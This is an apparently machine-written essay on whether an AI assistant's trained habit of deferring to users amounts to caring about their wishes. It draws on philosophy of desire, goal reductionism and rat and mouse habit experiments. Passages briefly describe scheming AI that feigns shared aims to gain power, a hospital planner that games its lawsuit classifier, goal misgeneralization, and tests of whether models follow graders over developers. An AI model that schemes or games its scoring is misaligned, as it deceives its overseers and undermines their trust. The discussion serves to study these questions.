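# Whether a trained habit of doing what people seem to want amounts to caring about what they want

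## The question and the terms it needs

Developers train AI assistants on requests from many people who want different things, such as a short answer or every step. A neural network, the kind of program inside these assistants, could handle this variety by learning a separate response for each kind of request. It could also learn a single disposition to work out what the person seems to want and then do it. "General deference" is a neutral name for this disposition because it doesn't specify whether the network has picked up a fixed habit or has come to care about what people want.

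General deference is hard to tell apart from caring about people's wishes, because either would make a system change its behavior whenever its beliefs about those wishes changed. Yet a well-known definition of AI alignment depends on the difference. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), Paul Christiano called an AI aligned with an operator H when it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano used the more specific name "intent alignment" for this property. Whether a system meets the definition depends on what counts as "trying", and Christiano concedes in the essay that it is unclear how to apply words like "intention" and "motive" to an AI system.

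### Three assistants for Mara

Suppose an assistant books meetings for Mara, who likes them in the morning. Three versions of the assistant have served her equally well so far.

One version always books mornings. It has learned a fixed-content rule, which is a rule to produce a particular behavior whatever anyone wants. Another version, trained with many users, has learned general deference, so it books whatever its current user seems to want. The last version wants Mara to get what she wants, whatever that turns out to be. Philosophers would call this a *de dicto* desire.

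The sentence "Priya wants to hear the number-one song" has two readings. On the *de dicto* reading (Latin for "about what is said"), Priya wants to hear whichever song tops the chart, so if another song takes its place next week, she will want to hear that one. The description "number-one song" is part of what she wants. On the *de re* reading ("about the thing"), she wants to hear a particular song that happens to be at number one, though she may not know that it is. A change in next week's chart would not affect what she wants.

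Beliefs show the same ambiguity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The De Re/De Dicto Distinction* takes its example from the philosopher W. V. Quine: "Ralph believes that someone is a spy." Ralph may merely believe that spies exist, as most people do, or he may believe that a particular person is a spy. On a common analysis, these readings differ in scope, with "someone" falling inside what Ralph believes on the first and outside it on the second.

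For desire, Lillehammer (1997), in *Smith on Moral Fetishism*, uses another of Quine's sentences, "I want a sloop". The paper discusses whether good people act from a de dicto desire to do what is right. Lillehammer points out that a desire to perform *some* right action or other would not explain why a person's motives change whenever their moral views do. The desire has to be the general one that, if an action is right, one performs it. De dicto caring about wishes needs the same form. An assistant that wanted Mara to get something or other that she wants could stop after one good booking, whereas a caring assistant wants it to be true that, if Mara wants a thing, she gets it.

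Christiano's definition is de dicto by design. In his example, an assistant buys apples for H because it believes H likes them, but H prefers oranges. The assistant still counts as aligned because it was trying to do what H wants, even though it was wrong about what that was.

An assistant that cared de re about what Mara wants would want her to have morning meetings for their own sake, not because she wants them. If she came to prefer afternoons, it would keep working for mornings. Honesty and short answers are more familiar candidates. A system might value either one, and people might in fact want it, but that wouldn't be why the system valued it.

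### The versions as formulas

Let x be the situation, including the calendar, the request and anything else the assistant can read. Let w be a wish Mara might have. The assistant cannot observe her wish, so it has a belief b, which gives each possible w a probability b(w). The inferred wish is what the assistant takes Mara to want on this evidence. Let a be an action and o an outcome.

The fixed-content rule is a function of the situation alone:

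a = f(x)

General deference is a function of the situation and the belief, and training determines which function it is:

a = g(x, b)

De dicto caring needs two more quantities. P(o | a, x) is the probability, by the assistant's lights, that action a leads to outcome o in situation x. S(o, w) is a score for how well outcome o satisfies wish w. The caring assistant picks the action a with the highest value of

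Σ b(w) × P(o | a, x) × S(o, w)

where the sum runs over every wish w and every outcome o. In words, it picks the action that it expects to satisfy Mara best, given its uncertainty both about what she wants and about what its actions will do.

Suppose the assistant is 80% confident that Mara wants a morning meeting and 20% confident that she wants an afternoon one. There is a 90% chance that the meeting ends up in the half of the day the assistant requests; otherwise colleagues move it to the other half. A meeting in the half she wants scores 1, and any other scores 0. Requesting the morning has an expected score of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and requesting the afternoon has an expected score of 0.26, so the caring assistant requests the morning. If its confidence that she wants a morning meeting drops to 20%, the expected scores swap and it requests the afternoon.

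| Version | What the choice depends on | Slot requested when b favors mornings | Slot requested when b favors afternoons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-content rule | x | Morning | Morning |
| General deference | x and b | Morning | Afternoon |
| De dicto caring | x, b, P and S | Morning | Afternoon |

### What a change of belief can reveal

The last two columns describe a belief-tracking test, which changes what a system believes people want and checks whether its behavior changes to match. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents such a test for language models, designed to show whether a model follows its developer or its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. A model that follows the developer and one that follows the grader give the same outputs unless they believe that the grader rewards something other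 than what the developer intends.

To create such beliefs, the researchers trained copies of a model on synthetic documents, such as memos and news articles, that presented an invented fact as true. They did not state the preference in the prompt, because a capable model might disbelieve it, or recognize a test and do what it thought the examiner wanted. Each experiment used two copies with opposite beliefs. One copy's documents described a grader that prefers some feature of computer code and users who prefer its opposite, and the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers then measured the difference in how often the two copies produced the feature.

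The pairing solves a problem that spoiled an earlier design. When the documents described only one party's preference, models inferred what the other parties preferred. One model, which the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned from the documents that European law favored a certain coding style. It inferred that the leadership must endorse the law, and adopted the style. Its belief about the law affected its behavior only by changing what it believed about the leadership.

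For Mara, the test would need two copies of each assistant. One would learn that Mara prefers mornings and her employer prefers afternoons, and the other would learn the reverse. The mornings-only assistant books mornings at the same rate in both copies, so the difference is zero. The deferring and caring assistants both change their bookings to follow Mara's wish. The test can establish whether a system tracks wishes, and whose, but it cannot separate general deference from de dicto caring, because both formulas contain b. It would also miss de re caring, because an assistant that wanted morning meetings for their own sake would produce the same result as the fixed-content rule.

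### What actions cause

P appears in the formula for de dicto caring but need not play any part in g. Suppose a faulty update reverses Mara's calendar, so that requesting a morning meeting usually produces an afternoon one, and vice versa. The assistant reads a notice about the fault. Mara still wants mornings, and b has not changed. The caring assistant recalculates with the new P, finds that requesting the afternoon is now worth 0.74, and requests the afternoon to get her a morning. A deferring assistant might do the same, but it might instead have learned to match the name of the slot to the inferred wish, which always worked in training because the name and the result always agreed. That assistant would request the morning, even though its belief about what Mara wants is accurate.

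In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) treat this kind of sensitivity as the mark of an agent, which they define, roughly, as a system that would change how it acts if its actions had different effects. In their example, a mouse on ice steps left or right. It goes the way it steps with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so stepping right gets the cheese 70% of the time. Moving the cheese is like changing Mara's wish. Changing the ice so that the mouse usually slips is like reversing her calendar, because the cheese stays where it was but the best step is now to the left. The mouse must also have a chance to find out about the ice. Mara's assistant needs the notice for the same reason, since even a caring assistant would book the wrong slot if its P were false.

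By this definition a thermostat is not an agent, since it would not adapt if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most policies produced by reinforcement learning (training by reward), because the policy is frozen once training ends. That conclusion seems hasty for a language model. Its weights may be frozen, but it can read a notice about a broken calendar, and the notice is part of x. Whether it then acts correctly depends on the g it learned. Other systems fall in between. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) describes robotic grippers that partly compensate when one gripper becomes less responsive to commands.

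### When the two functions are the same

Suppose that g responds correctly to P in every situation and under every belief. Then for any x and b it returns the action that maximizes the sum, so general deference and de dicto caring are the same function, except where actions tie. Such a g is mathematically possible because, once P and S are fixed, the best action depends only on x and b, so g can always be the function that gives the caring assistant's choices.

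The same point holds in assistance games, where a human and a robot act together over many steps toward an objective that only the human knows at the start. This gives the robot reasons to watch and ask questions that a one-step formula leaves out. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the robot's policy depends on the state, the robot's belief and the human's latest action. If we count the human's action as part of the situation, this policy has the form g(x, b), even when it is optimal.

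The philosophical question is whether, if the functions are identical, anything else, such as how the system arrives at its choice, still separates deferring from caring. The empirical question is how close the functions come to being identical in any trained system.

In one experiment, a learned response did as well as explicit planning. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help build houses in Minecraft without seeing the design. The assistant predicted the design from the builder's moves and searched through possible actions before choosing one. The researchers then switched off the search and let the network act on its immediate response. With a simulated human builder, the pair completed 79.8% of the house with search and 80.2% without it. The network could hardly have been recalling memorized answers, since there were more than 10^400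 possible designs and the test houses were new to it. But it had learned by imitating the search, and placing a block did the same thing in the test as in training, so the experiment varied what the builder wanted but not P.

Mathematical results address P more directly. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that an agent which is competent at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have encoded what its actions cause. Their method offers the agent a choice between two goals that it cannot both pursue. Its choice gives evidence about which goal is likelier to succeed, and enough such choices yield an estimate of P. The error in the estimate is at most

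√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where n is the largest number of sub-goals the agent can handle in sequence and δ is its failure rate relative to the best possible agent. With n = 51 and δ = 0.1, a true probability of one half comes out within about 0.11. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that cannot observe everything, which is closer to the position of an assistant that has to guess at a wish.

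The guarantee has limits that matter for Mara. Richens and colleagues proved that even a perfect policy need not reveal anything about P when the agent must reach its goal with its very next action, and a single booking is much like that. They also caution that their theorem shows that the policy contains a model of the world, not that the agent uses it to plan. The theorem also assumes an environment that stays the same, whereas Mara's calendar changed. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) shows that an agent that performs well across a large set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate model of causes and effects. A deferring assistant that kept serving Mara through every sort of fault could not be relying on a simple match between wishes and slot names, and would need much of the information that the caring assistant uses.

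People disagree about whether carrying and responding to that information amounts to caring. One view is that general deference is caring, because there is nothing more to wanting people to get what they want than reliably doing what they want, however their wishes might vary. A second view is that caring requires pursuing an outcome, so a system cares only if it acts because of what it expects its action to bring about. Psychologists draw a similar distinction between goal-directed and habitual action in animals. A third view is that "habit" names several properties that can occur separately, and that a trained system may have some of them and lack others, so there is no single answer to whether its deference is a habit.

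## The view that general deference is caring

People usually judge what someone wants from what that person does and would do. Suppose a neighbor offers to drive Mara to the airport, takes another route when the road is closed, and comes later when her flight is delayed. The neighbor evidently wants her to catch the plane. On the view that general deference is caring, wanting is the whole pattern of actual and possible responses, not a separate inner state behind them, so a system with a general enough pattern of such responses wants things too.

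### Wanting as a disposition to act

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory of desire identifies a desire with a disposition to act. On the simplest version, an organism desires something if it is disposed to act so as to bring that thing about. This is too broad, because a woman who tends to stutter is disposed to bring about stuttering but doesn't want to stutter. The mornings-only assistant is disposed to produce morning meetings in much the same way.

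Many philosophers therefore prefer a version that includes beliefs, which Michael Smith has defended. On this version, an organism desires something if it is disposed to take whatever actions it believes are likely to bring that thing about. Suppose an assistant is disposed to do whatever it believes is likely to get Mara what she wants, whatever that might be. By this definition, the assistant desires that Mara get what she wants, which is de dicto caring. The definition sets no conditions on where the disposition came from or what goes on inside the organism, so it doesn't matter that the assistant acquired it in training.

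Under this definition, though, deference counts as wanting only if it adapts to changes in what actions cause as well as to changes in what people wish. A deferring assistant that merely matches slot names to wishes doesn't qualify, because it would ignore the notice about Mara's reversed calendar. Someone who calls deference caring merely because it tracks wishes is relying on the simple theory, and the stutter is a counterexample to that theory.

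Dennis Stampe found a counterexample to even the improved version. A tennis player believes that serving in a certain way will make him double-fault, and the belief makes him so nervous that he serves that way. He is disposed to do what he believes will cause a double fault, yet he doesn't want one. Ruth Millikan and David Papineau can handle this case because they hold that a desire has the function of bringing about its object, as a heart has the function of pumping blood. Causing double faults is not the function of the player's belief. This repair makes a trained assistant's training history relevant again. If training strengthened deference because it got people what they wanted, that may be its function, but if the reason was that graders liked the outputs, its function may be to win approval.

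### Dispositions to feel and to think

Most people would expect someone who cares to have certain feelings and thoughts as well. *A Dispositionalist Approach to Desire and Valuing* (Schwitzgebel, 2024) includes them in a theory called liberal dispositionalism. In this theory, a parent who wants a daughter to do well in school has behavioral dispositions, such as encouraging her and not interfering with her homework. The parent also has phenomenal dispositions, which concern conscious experience, such as feeling disappointed when she fails, and cognitive dispositions, such as making plans for her education and rejecting the idea that she should drop out to work in fashion.

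These dispositions hold only other things being equal, so a sensible parent would not encourage homework during a house fire. No one has all of them, either. Schwitzgebel compares desires to personality traits. A person is an extravert if they fit the pattern of extraversion closely enough, whatever kind of brain produces the fit. On this theory a desire is a "habitual posture toward the world", so it is odd to ask whether a disposition is a habit or a desire.

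In *Superficialism About Belief*, Schwitzgebel argues for ignoring inner architecture when deciding what someone believes. Suppose Trina believes that plaid dungarees are hideous, and Jordan would say, do, feel and infer all the same things but has a very different architecture. If we said that Jordan only "schmelieves" it, we would still need a word for what the two have in common, since that is our reason not to buy either of them dungarees for a birthday. That word would be more useful than "believes", and people would end up using it instead. The same goes for caring. If two assistants would treat Mara identically whatever happened, and had the same experiences if they had any, she would have little use for a word that applied to only one of them.

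Of these dispositions, a language model could most easily have the behavioral ones, especially if it can use a calendar or send messages. Schwitzgebel defines "belief*" as belief without any commitment to consciousness. Roughly, a model believes* that Paris is the capital of France if it consistently outputs this when asked, uses it to answer related questions, rarely contradicts it, and maintains it unless given new evidence. We can define desire* in the same way. An assistant would desire* that Mara get what she wants if it chose actions to that end across many kinds of task, rarely acted against it, and did not stop when she rephrased a request in some irrelevant way.

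In March 2025 Schwitzgebel thought that language models were generally too inconsistent to have beliefs*, except about widely shared knowledge. ChatGPT 4.5 sometimes rated waffles above eggs and sometimes the reverse. When asked which element is two places to the right of manganese, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered iron and then concluded that it was cobalt. Much stronger models have since replaced these, so the verdict is out of date, but it is still reasonable to require stability.

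An assistant also seems able to have cognitive dispositions, which Schwitzgebel understands as dispositions to enter states that we can in turn describe through behavior and experience. If an assistant learns that Mara's flight has moved, infers that she will miss a meeting, and plans to reschedule it, it has at least the behavioral side of such a disposition.

The phenomenal dispositions are the obstacle for this view, since a system that is not conscious cannot have them. Schwitzgebel reports a strong consensus that AI systems are not yet meaningfully conscious, but he expects that consensus to break down, with no agreed test to replace it. On his account of belief, something with no experiences could at best be an in-between case of believing, and the account of desire has the same structure. So an assistant that deferred perfectly but felt nothing would not fully care. Agnieszka Jaworska's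 account of caring about a person, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, puts even more weight on emotion, such as fear when the person is in danger and relief when the danger passes.

There are two ways to answer the objection that caring requires feelings. One is to say that a system has a desire if it has enough of the typical features of desire. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) reports that Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever use such a theory to argue that language models have desires. The theory lists eight features, including taking pleasure in getting the desired thing and noticing information that bears on it, and none is essential. The other answer is that feelings matter to caring in the full human sense but not in the sense at issue here. Christiano's definition of alignment, for example, doesn't mention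 feelings.

### Habits and the intentional stance

A distinction in Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949) suggests that general deference is not a habit. Some dispositions are "single-track", meaning they show themselves in nearly the same way each time, as a smoker's habit does in smoking. Others show themselves in indefinitely many ways. To convey Elizabeth Bennet's pride, Jane Austen had to describe what Elizabeth did, said, thought and felt in many different situations, because there is no one thing that proud people do. In a comment on Schwitzgebel's post, Michael Kremer quotes Ryle's similar description of conceit, which includes boasting, daydreaming about triumphs, and tiring quickly of unflattering conversations.

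General deference looks more like pride than like smoking. Depending on what the person wants, it might lead to a booking, a poem, a clarifying question or silence. To distinguish dispositions like these from single-track ones like smoking, we have to sort the acts without using the name of the disposition. If "doing what the person seems to want" counted as a single type of act, then "acting proudly" would too, and Elizabeth Bennet's pride would be single-track.

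Ryle also held that someone acting from mere habit repeats earlier performances, whereas someone acting intelligently is still learning. A person strolling along a pavement walks by habit, but a mountaineer crossing icy rocks in the dark pays attention to every step and adjusts. This standard is harder for trained networks to meet. An assistant whose weights no longer change can still adjust within a conversation, and if it does so after Mara complains, it is more like the mountaineer. An assistant that keeps repeating the booking she complained about is not like the mountaineer, however many kinds of task it can do.

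Even if general deference isn't a habit, it takes a further argument to show that it is caring. Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance supplies one. Dennett described three ways to predict what something will do. We take the physical stance when we use its physical makeup and the laws of physics, and the design stance when we assume that it will work as designed. We take the intentional stance when we work out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation, and predict that it will act sensibly on those beliefs and desires. Dennett held that a system really has beliefs and desires if the intentional stance reliably predicts its behavior across many circumstances.

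Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, state the broader doctrine, interpretationism, in a form that applies directly to language models. On this doctrine, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behavior well. They note that very simple creatures could meet this condition, and that the doctrine doesn't presuppose consciousness.

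Generality matters because it changes how we predict an assistant's behavior. We can predict the mornings-only assistant just by knowing that it books mornings. No such summary works for an assistant that handles unfamiliar requests from thousands of people, so the practical way to predict its behavior is to ask what the person seems to want and what would bring that about. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, points out that if humans produced outputs like those of language models, we would assume that they wanted to give cooperative responses. An interpretationist would assume the same about the model, unless some other desire, such as a desire for approval, predicted its behavior better.

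David Chalmers uses the terms "quasi-belief" and "quasi-desire" to avoid the dispute. As Congdon (2025) explains in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Chalmers defines quasi-belief the way interpretationists define belief, but only as a stipulation about how to use a new word. Someone could therefore agree that Mara's assistant quasi-wants her to get what she wants and still doubt that it wants this. The view that general deference is caring needs the stronger claim that quasi-wanting this is enough for wanting it.

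### Goal reductionism

The AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, make a similar claim about trained networks. They criticize an argument that AI systems will probably become schemers, which pretend to share human aims so that they can gain power. The argument's premise is that far more of the possible goals would lead an AI to scheme than would not. Belrose and Pope reject this kind of counting altogether, but they think it appeals to people partly because people picture training as choosing a goal, which then explains the behavior.

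They call that picture goal realism. Their alternative, goal reductionism, treats talk of goals as just a way of sorting patterns of behavior. On this view, a network learns many heuristics that operate in different contexts, and people may or may not find it convenient to summarize these as a goal. If they are right, an assistant whose heuristics reliably get Mara what she wants is not missing anything further that would make it care.

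Joe Carlsmith, whose report on scheming Belrose and Pope criticize, describes a picture in which a network has a "goal slot" and a separate engine for achieving whatever is in the slot. Belrose and Pope first reply that networks generally do better when developers train them as a whole for a task than when they assemble them from separate reusable modules. They quote the researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that full separation is inefficient because the system would have to keep information that is useless for its present goal in case another goal needed it, and could not take shortcuts that suit the present goal.

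This argument applies less strongly to general deference than to most dispositions. A system that must serve whatever wish it encounters needs information about many goals, and the wish it infers works rather like the contents of a slot. The argument may still rule out a second, higher-level slot that contains "do what people want" but could just as well contain something else.

In the discussion that followed the post, one critic objected that evolution also shaped organisms as wholes, yet they turned out very modular. The authors' side replied that nobody had defined modularity clearly enough for it to be useful. If so, the vagueness also counts against their own confidence that goal modules won't appear.

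### The hospital planner and the frog

Belrose and Pope also argue that even an explicit inner objective need not describe what a system does. They imagine a hospital system that uses a language model to generate N possible plans for an operation. A classifier estimates the chance that each plan will lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. Its inner objective is to minimize lawsuits, but its behavior also depends on which plans the language model tends to generate. If N is huge, the system will find plans that fool the classifier, such as having the staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate. Belrose and Pope don't expect it to blackmail the hospital administrator into canceling surgeries, because such plans don't best match the simple features that separated safe plans from risky ones in the classifier's training data.

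The example shows that calling a component an "objective" doesn't establish what the whole system pursues. But this classifier scores plans by how closely they resemble past plans, and the system has no model of what a plan would cause. In terms of the caring assistant's formula, it has a crude S and no P. Belrose and Pope anticipate the objection that a real inner optimizer would be more sophisticated, and reply that it would still use scores from an internal classifier to select among computations. If those scores came from an accurate model of consequences, however, the selected plans would actually avoid lawsuits, and the inner objective would be a good guide to the system's behavior.

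Their next argument draws on the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who asked what a frog is snapping at when it snaps at a fly. Where most small black dots are flies, a frog that aims at dots eats just as well as one that aims at flies, so natural selection cannot favor either aim over the other. Fodor thought this was a serious problem for the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope agree with the philosopher Alex Rosenberg that the mistake was to assume the frog has an inner goal with perfectly precise content. Evolution only had to produce frogs that behaved well in the situations they were likely to encounter, which is easier than giving them a precise goal, and Belrose and Pope say the same is true of training.

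For an assistant, what Mara wants and what she seems to want are like flies and black dots. If the two always coincided in training, a goal reductionist can reasonably say that there is no precise fact about which one the assistant's goal is about. That doesn't make the assistant's behavior equally unsettled. A reader of Belrose and Pope's post brought up a game-playing network that Langosco and colleagues (2023) trained on levels where a coin was always at the right-hand edge. The network learned to go right, not to collect the coin, as became clear when the coin was placed elsewhere. Randomizing the coin's position in a couple of percent of training episodes fixed the problem.

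Another reader questioned the phrase "likely to encounter", which describes the situations a system will face. A disposition that works very well in the conditions that produced it can have different results in new ones. Evolution shaped people in environments where their desires led to children, but many people now choose to have few or none, and South Korea's fertility rate fell to 0.78 children per woman.

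### The compression objection

The most interesting objection in the discussion was that the tendency that lets networks generalize could also give them goals. Training seems to favor simple functions, which is one explanation of why networks learn general patterns when they could have memorized their examples. A general-purpose search procedure, which takes a description of a problem and looks for a solution, could replace a vast number of separate heuristics with one simpler procedure. Training on enough different problems might therefore produce one, along with a place to put the goal. Another reader made a similar point about chess programs: "it's trying to win" predicts much the same moves as a list of the program's moves in every position, and is far shorter.

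The paper's defenders replied that nobody had rigorously defined "search" or shown that it would be compressive for neural networks, which might even be biased against it. They added that a network that did search internally would not necessarily pursue goals in a dangerous way. The critic who had raised the objection agreed that there was no rigorous definition, and doubted that internal search was compressive in the architectures of the time. This critic thought goal reductionism was probably mostly true of language models, though false of humans. But language models could already do a kind of search by imitating a person thinking aloud. Developers have since trained models to do far more of this thinking aloud, and researchers have found networks that plan even though their training method might be expected to produce only habits.

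I think the objection counts against only one half of goal reductionism. If training builds general-purpose search, then Belrose and Pope were wrong to expect only a collection of heuristics. But they could still say that, because of the behavior it produces, the search amounts to pursuing Mara's wishes.

The critic also objected to reducing goals to behavior. Someone who thinks goals reduce to something simpler could reduce them to an internal mechanism instead, and psychologists had good reasons for giving up behaviorism. The reply was that behaviorism is much more plausible for AI, because the equations used in training directly raise the probability of some actions and lower that of others. Training does change a network this way, but that doesn't settle what the changed network computes. Evolution also selected animals largely by what they did, and some evolved brains that plan.

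More recent work has continued both arguments. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) returns to the picture of an AI that ends up with one of a vast number of possible goals. Friedman and Duede make a new case for putting behavior first. Researchers often look for beliefs inside a language model with a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity to predict, say, whether a sentence is true. One such probe, trained on affirmative sentences, failed on negated ones. Friedman and Duede argue that even a better probe would have trouble telling whether a model believes something or merely accepts it for practical purposes. In people, we tell these apart by checking whether the attitude changes with the stakes. They suspect that desires will likewise require evidence from behavior in many different settings, and that perfect access to a model's internals may be neither necessary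 nor sufficient. This claim is about how to find out what a model wants, so it could be true even if wanting were an internal state.

### If two systems would always behave alike

In a footnote, Belrose and Pope argue that an agent's goal cannot change without its behavior changing in some possible scenario. To anyone who disagrees, they reply that a change of goal without any such change in behavior would have no practical consequences. Their argument implies that if two of Mara's assistants would act alike for every wish she could have, every fault in her calendar and every chance to ask her a question, then one cannot care about what she wants while the other does not.

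The conclusion holds no matter what the assistants are like inside. Schwitzgebel notes that behaviorists and interpretationists like Dennett are committed to saying that even an entity made of solid balsa wood would think plaid dungarees are hideous if it always acted and reacted like a person who thinks so. Ned Block objects to views of this kind on the grounds that a giant lookup table could behave intelligently without being intelligent. Schwitzgebel's own theory has a weaker commitment, because it allows that two systems that behave alike could differ in what they feel.

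The footnote also proves less than the view needs. Even if goals never change without some change in possible behavior, that could be because goals *cause* behavior. Schwitzgebel says explicitly that belief must consist in the superficial facts, not just vary with them. The practical argument is better. If a difference between two assistants would never show up in their behavior, Mara would have no reason to prefer either. The difference might still matter to the assistants if one had feelings that the other lacked.

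On this view, two assistants that have behaved alike so far may not care equally, because caring depends on what they would do in all possible situations, and Mara has seen only a few. The view also allows for partial caring, as liberal dispositionalism does for people who fit only some of a pattern. An assistant that did everything she wanted until her calendar broke would care about what she wants to some extent, but less than one that also coped with the fault.

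## The view that caring requires pursuing an outcome

A player piano plays whatever tune is on the paper roll its owner loads, so the music always follows the owner's wishes. Suppose a tuner lowers every string by a semitone. A pianist who wanted the audience to hear a waltz in its usual key would compensate by playing each note a semitone higher. The player piano would keep striking the same keys, because the sound it makes has no effect on which keys it strikes.

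On the view that caring requires pursuing an outcome, general deference could work like the player piano. Wanting something means choosing actions for the results one expects, and a system could respond to every possible wish without choosing its actions that way. An assistant that writes poems for one user and books meetings for another is like a player piano with a large library of rolls. Its range shows how many wishes it can respond to, but not whether it chooses actions for their expected results.

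If an assistant ignores the notice about Mara's reversed calendar, that is evidence of how it had been choosing slots all along. It may never have requested a morning slot in order to get Mara a morning meeting, even in the months when she always got one.

### Dickinson's two criteria

Psychologists who study animals needed a way to tell whether a rat presses a lever to get food or out of habit. Anthony Dickinson, a psychologist at Cambridge, developed one. *Goal-Directed and Habitual Processes*, a set of notes for philosophy students, quotes his 2016 definition. An action is goal-directed if it results from a representation of the action as causing the outcome and a representation of how much the outcome is currently worth to the agent. The two must also combine "in a way that rationalizes the action as instrumental for attaining the goal". This last condition excludes Stampe's tennis player,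 whose belief about double faults led him to serve one only by making him nervous.

According to Edward Thorndike's Law of Effect, by contrast, a habit forms when a reward strengthens the connection between an action and the stimuli present when the animal performed it. The same stimuli later trigger the action. In the notes' example, the sight of an empty glass may come to trigger pouring. The strength of the connection depends on past rewards, not on what the person now wants or what they believe pouring will do.

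Dickinson and Pérez (2018), in *Actions and Habits*, call the two requirements the desire criterion and the belief criterion. To check for desire, an experimenter changes the value of the outcome and sees whether the action changes too. To check for belief, the experimenter must show that this change in behavior depends on the action causing the outcome. Dickinson and Pérez also hold that the goal-directed and habitual systems run in parallel and their effects add together, so both can contribute to a single lever press.

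In the formula for de dicto caring, P(o | a, x) serves as the belief, and the scores S(o, w), weighted by b(w), serve as the desire.

### When the result loses its value

The classic test is in Adams and Dickinson (1981), *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food and received another kind for free. The experimenters then gave the rats an aversion to one of the foods by making them ill after they ate it. In the experimental group this was the food they had worked for, and in the control group it was the free food. Finally, all the rats could press the lever again, but this no longer produced anything.

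The rats pressed less if they had an aversion to the food they had worked for. Illness alone couldn't explain this, because both groups had been ill, and a later test confirmed that their aversions were about equally strong. The rats also couldn't have learned during the final test that pressing now brought something nasty, because it brought nothing. They must have learned at one time that pressing produced this food and at another that the food was now bad, and then combined the two. The result held whether the rats met the two foods on separate days or alternately within a session.

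An outcome can also become more valuable. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) describes an experiment in which thirsty rats pressed a lever for either water or a salty solution. When the experimenters later deprived the rats of salt, those that had earned the salty solution pressed more eagerly than the others, even though the lever now delivered nothing. They had evidently learned about the salt before they needed it.

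Longer training can remove this sensitivity. Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, trained 27 mice to press a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink. In the main stage of training, a press produced a drink only after a varying interval that averaged 30 seconds. Some mice had two daily sessions on this schedule and others had seven. Before each test, a mouse spent 45 minutes drinking as much as it liked, either of the flavor it had worked for or of the other one, and then had ten minutes with a lever that delivered nothing. For each mouse the researchers calculated

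presses when devalued / (presses when devalued + presses when valued)

A mouse that pressed the lever 20 times after filling up on its training flavor, the one the lever used to produce, and 60 times after filling up on the other flavor would score 0.25. A mouse that pressed equally often on both days would score 0.5. The mice with less training pressed much less after filling up on the training flavor (p < 0.0001), while the mice with more training showed no reliable difference between the two days (p = 0.63).

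Dickinson argued that a habit forms when an animal no longer experiences how its rewards vary with its rate of pressing. Long training can have this effect because the animal comes to press so steadily. A schedule that ties rewards only loosely to the rate of pressing can therefore produce a habit even after little training. Long training also does not always produce a habit. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* (2019) notes that many experiments found actions still sensitive to the value of the outcome after extensive training.

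An animal can also pass the value test without pursuing the outcome. In *Effects of Limited and Extended Pavlovian Training on Devaluation Sensitivity*, Keefer, Bacharach and colleagues (2020) used a procedure in which a lever appears shortly before food arrives, regardless of what the rat does. Some rats go to the lever, and others go to the place where the food will come. Earlier studies had found that devaluing the food affects only the second group. Since approaching doesn't earn the food, a rat could approach less after devaluation without any belief about what approaching does, which is why the belief criterion matters.

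Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, found a similar complication within a single task. Sixteen thirsty rats learned to get sugar water by performing two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. Half the rats were then given an injection that made them ill right after a session with the sugar water; the others got it six hours later, too late to connect it with the drink. In a test the next day without sugar water, the rats injected right away performed the final action less than the others did, but the first action just as much. In a second experiment, the first action declined only in rats that had tasted the sugar water again after being ill. Balleine and colleagues concluded that an expectation of reward, which cues alone can arouse, drives the final action,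 while the first action depends on what the animal has learned from experience about the outcome's value. A drop in one action after devaluation is therefore weak evidence of a desire unless the experiment rules out such cues.

### When the action stops causing the result

An experimenter can instead keep the food equally attractive and change what the action does. Dolan and Dayan describe making the food equally available whether or not the animal presses, in which case a goal-directed animal presses less. A harsher method is an omission schedule, in which the animal gets food only if it does not press.

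Manusky and colleagues put their mice on a schedule of this kind. A drink arrived every 20 seconds, but each press restarted the wait. The mice with more training pressed more than the others and got fewer drinks. In another experiment, the researchers suppressed activity in the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region involved in habits. Mice with long training then became sensitive to both the value of the drink and the reversed effect of pressing.

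In these mice the two kinds of sensitivity disappeared and returned together, but an animal can also show one without the other. Exton-McGuinness, Patton and colleagues (2014), in *Reconsolidation of a well-learned instrumental memory*, gave rats a drug that interferes with memory just before a switch to a new reward schedule. Rats that went through the switch later pressed less for food that the researchers had devalued, whether or not they had received the drug. When poking their noses into a hole began to be rewarded twice as often as pressing, however, undrugged rats poked more and more, while drugged rats did not. On an omission schedule, undrugged rats pressed less than rats that received food on the same timetable regardless of what they did, but drugged rats did not. The omission groups had only four rats each, and the drugged rats started out pressing less, which left less room for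 a drop. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a system sensitive to the value of an outcome is also sensitive to whether its actions cause that outcome.

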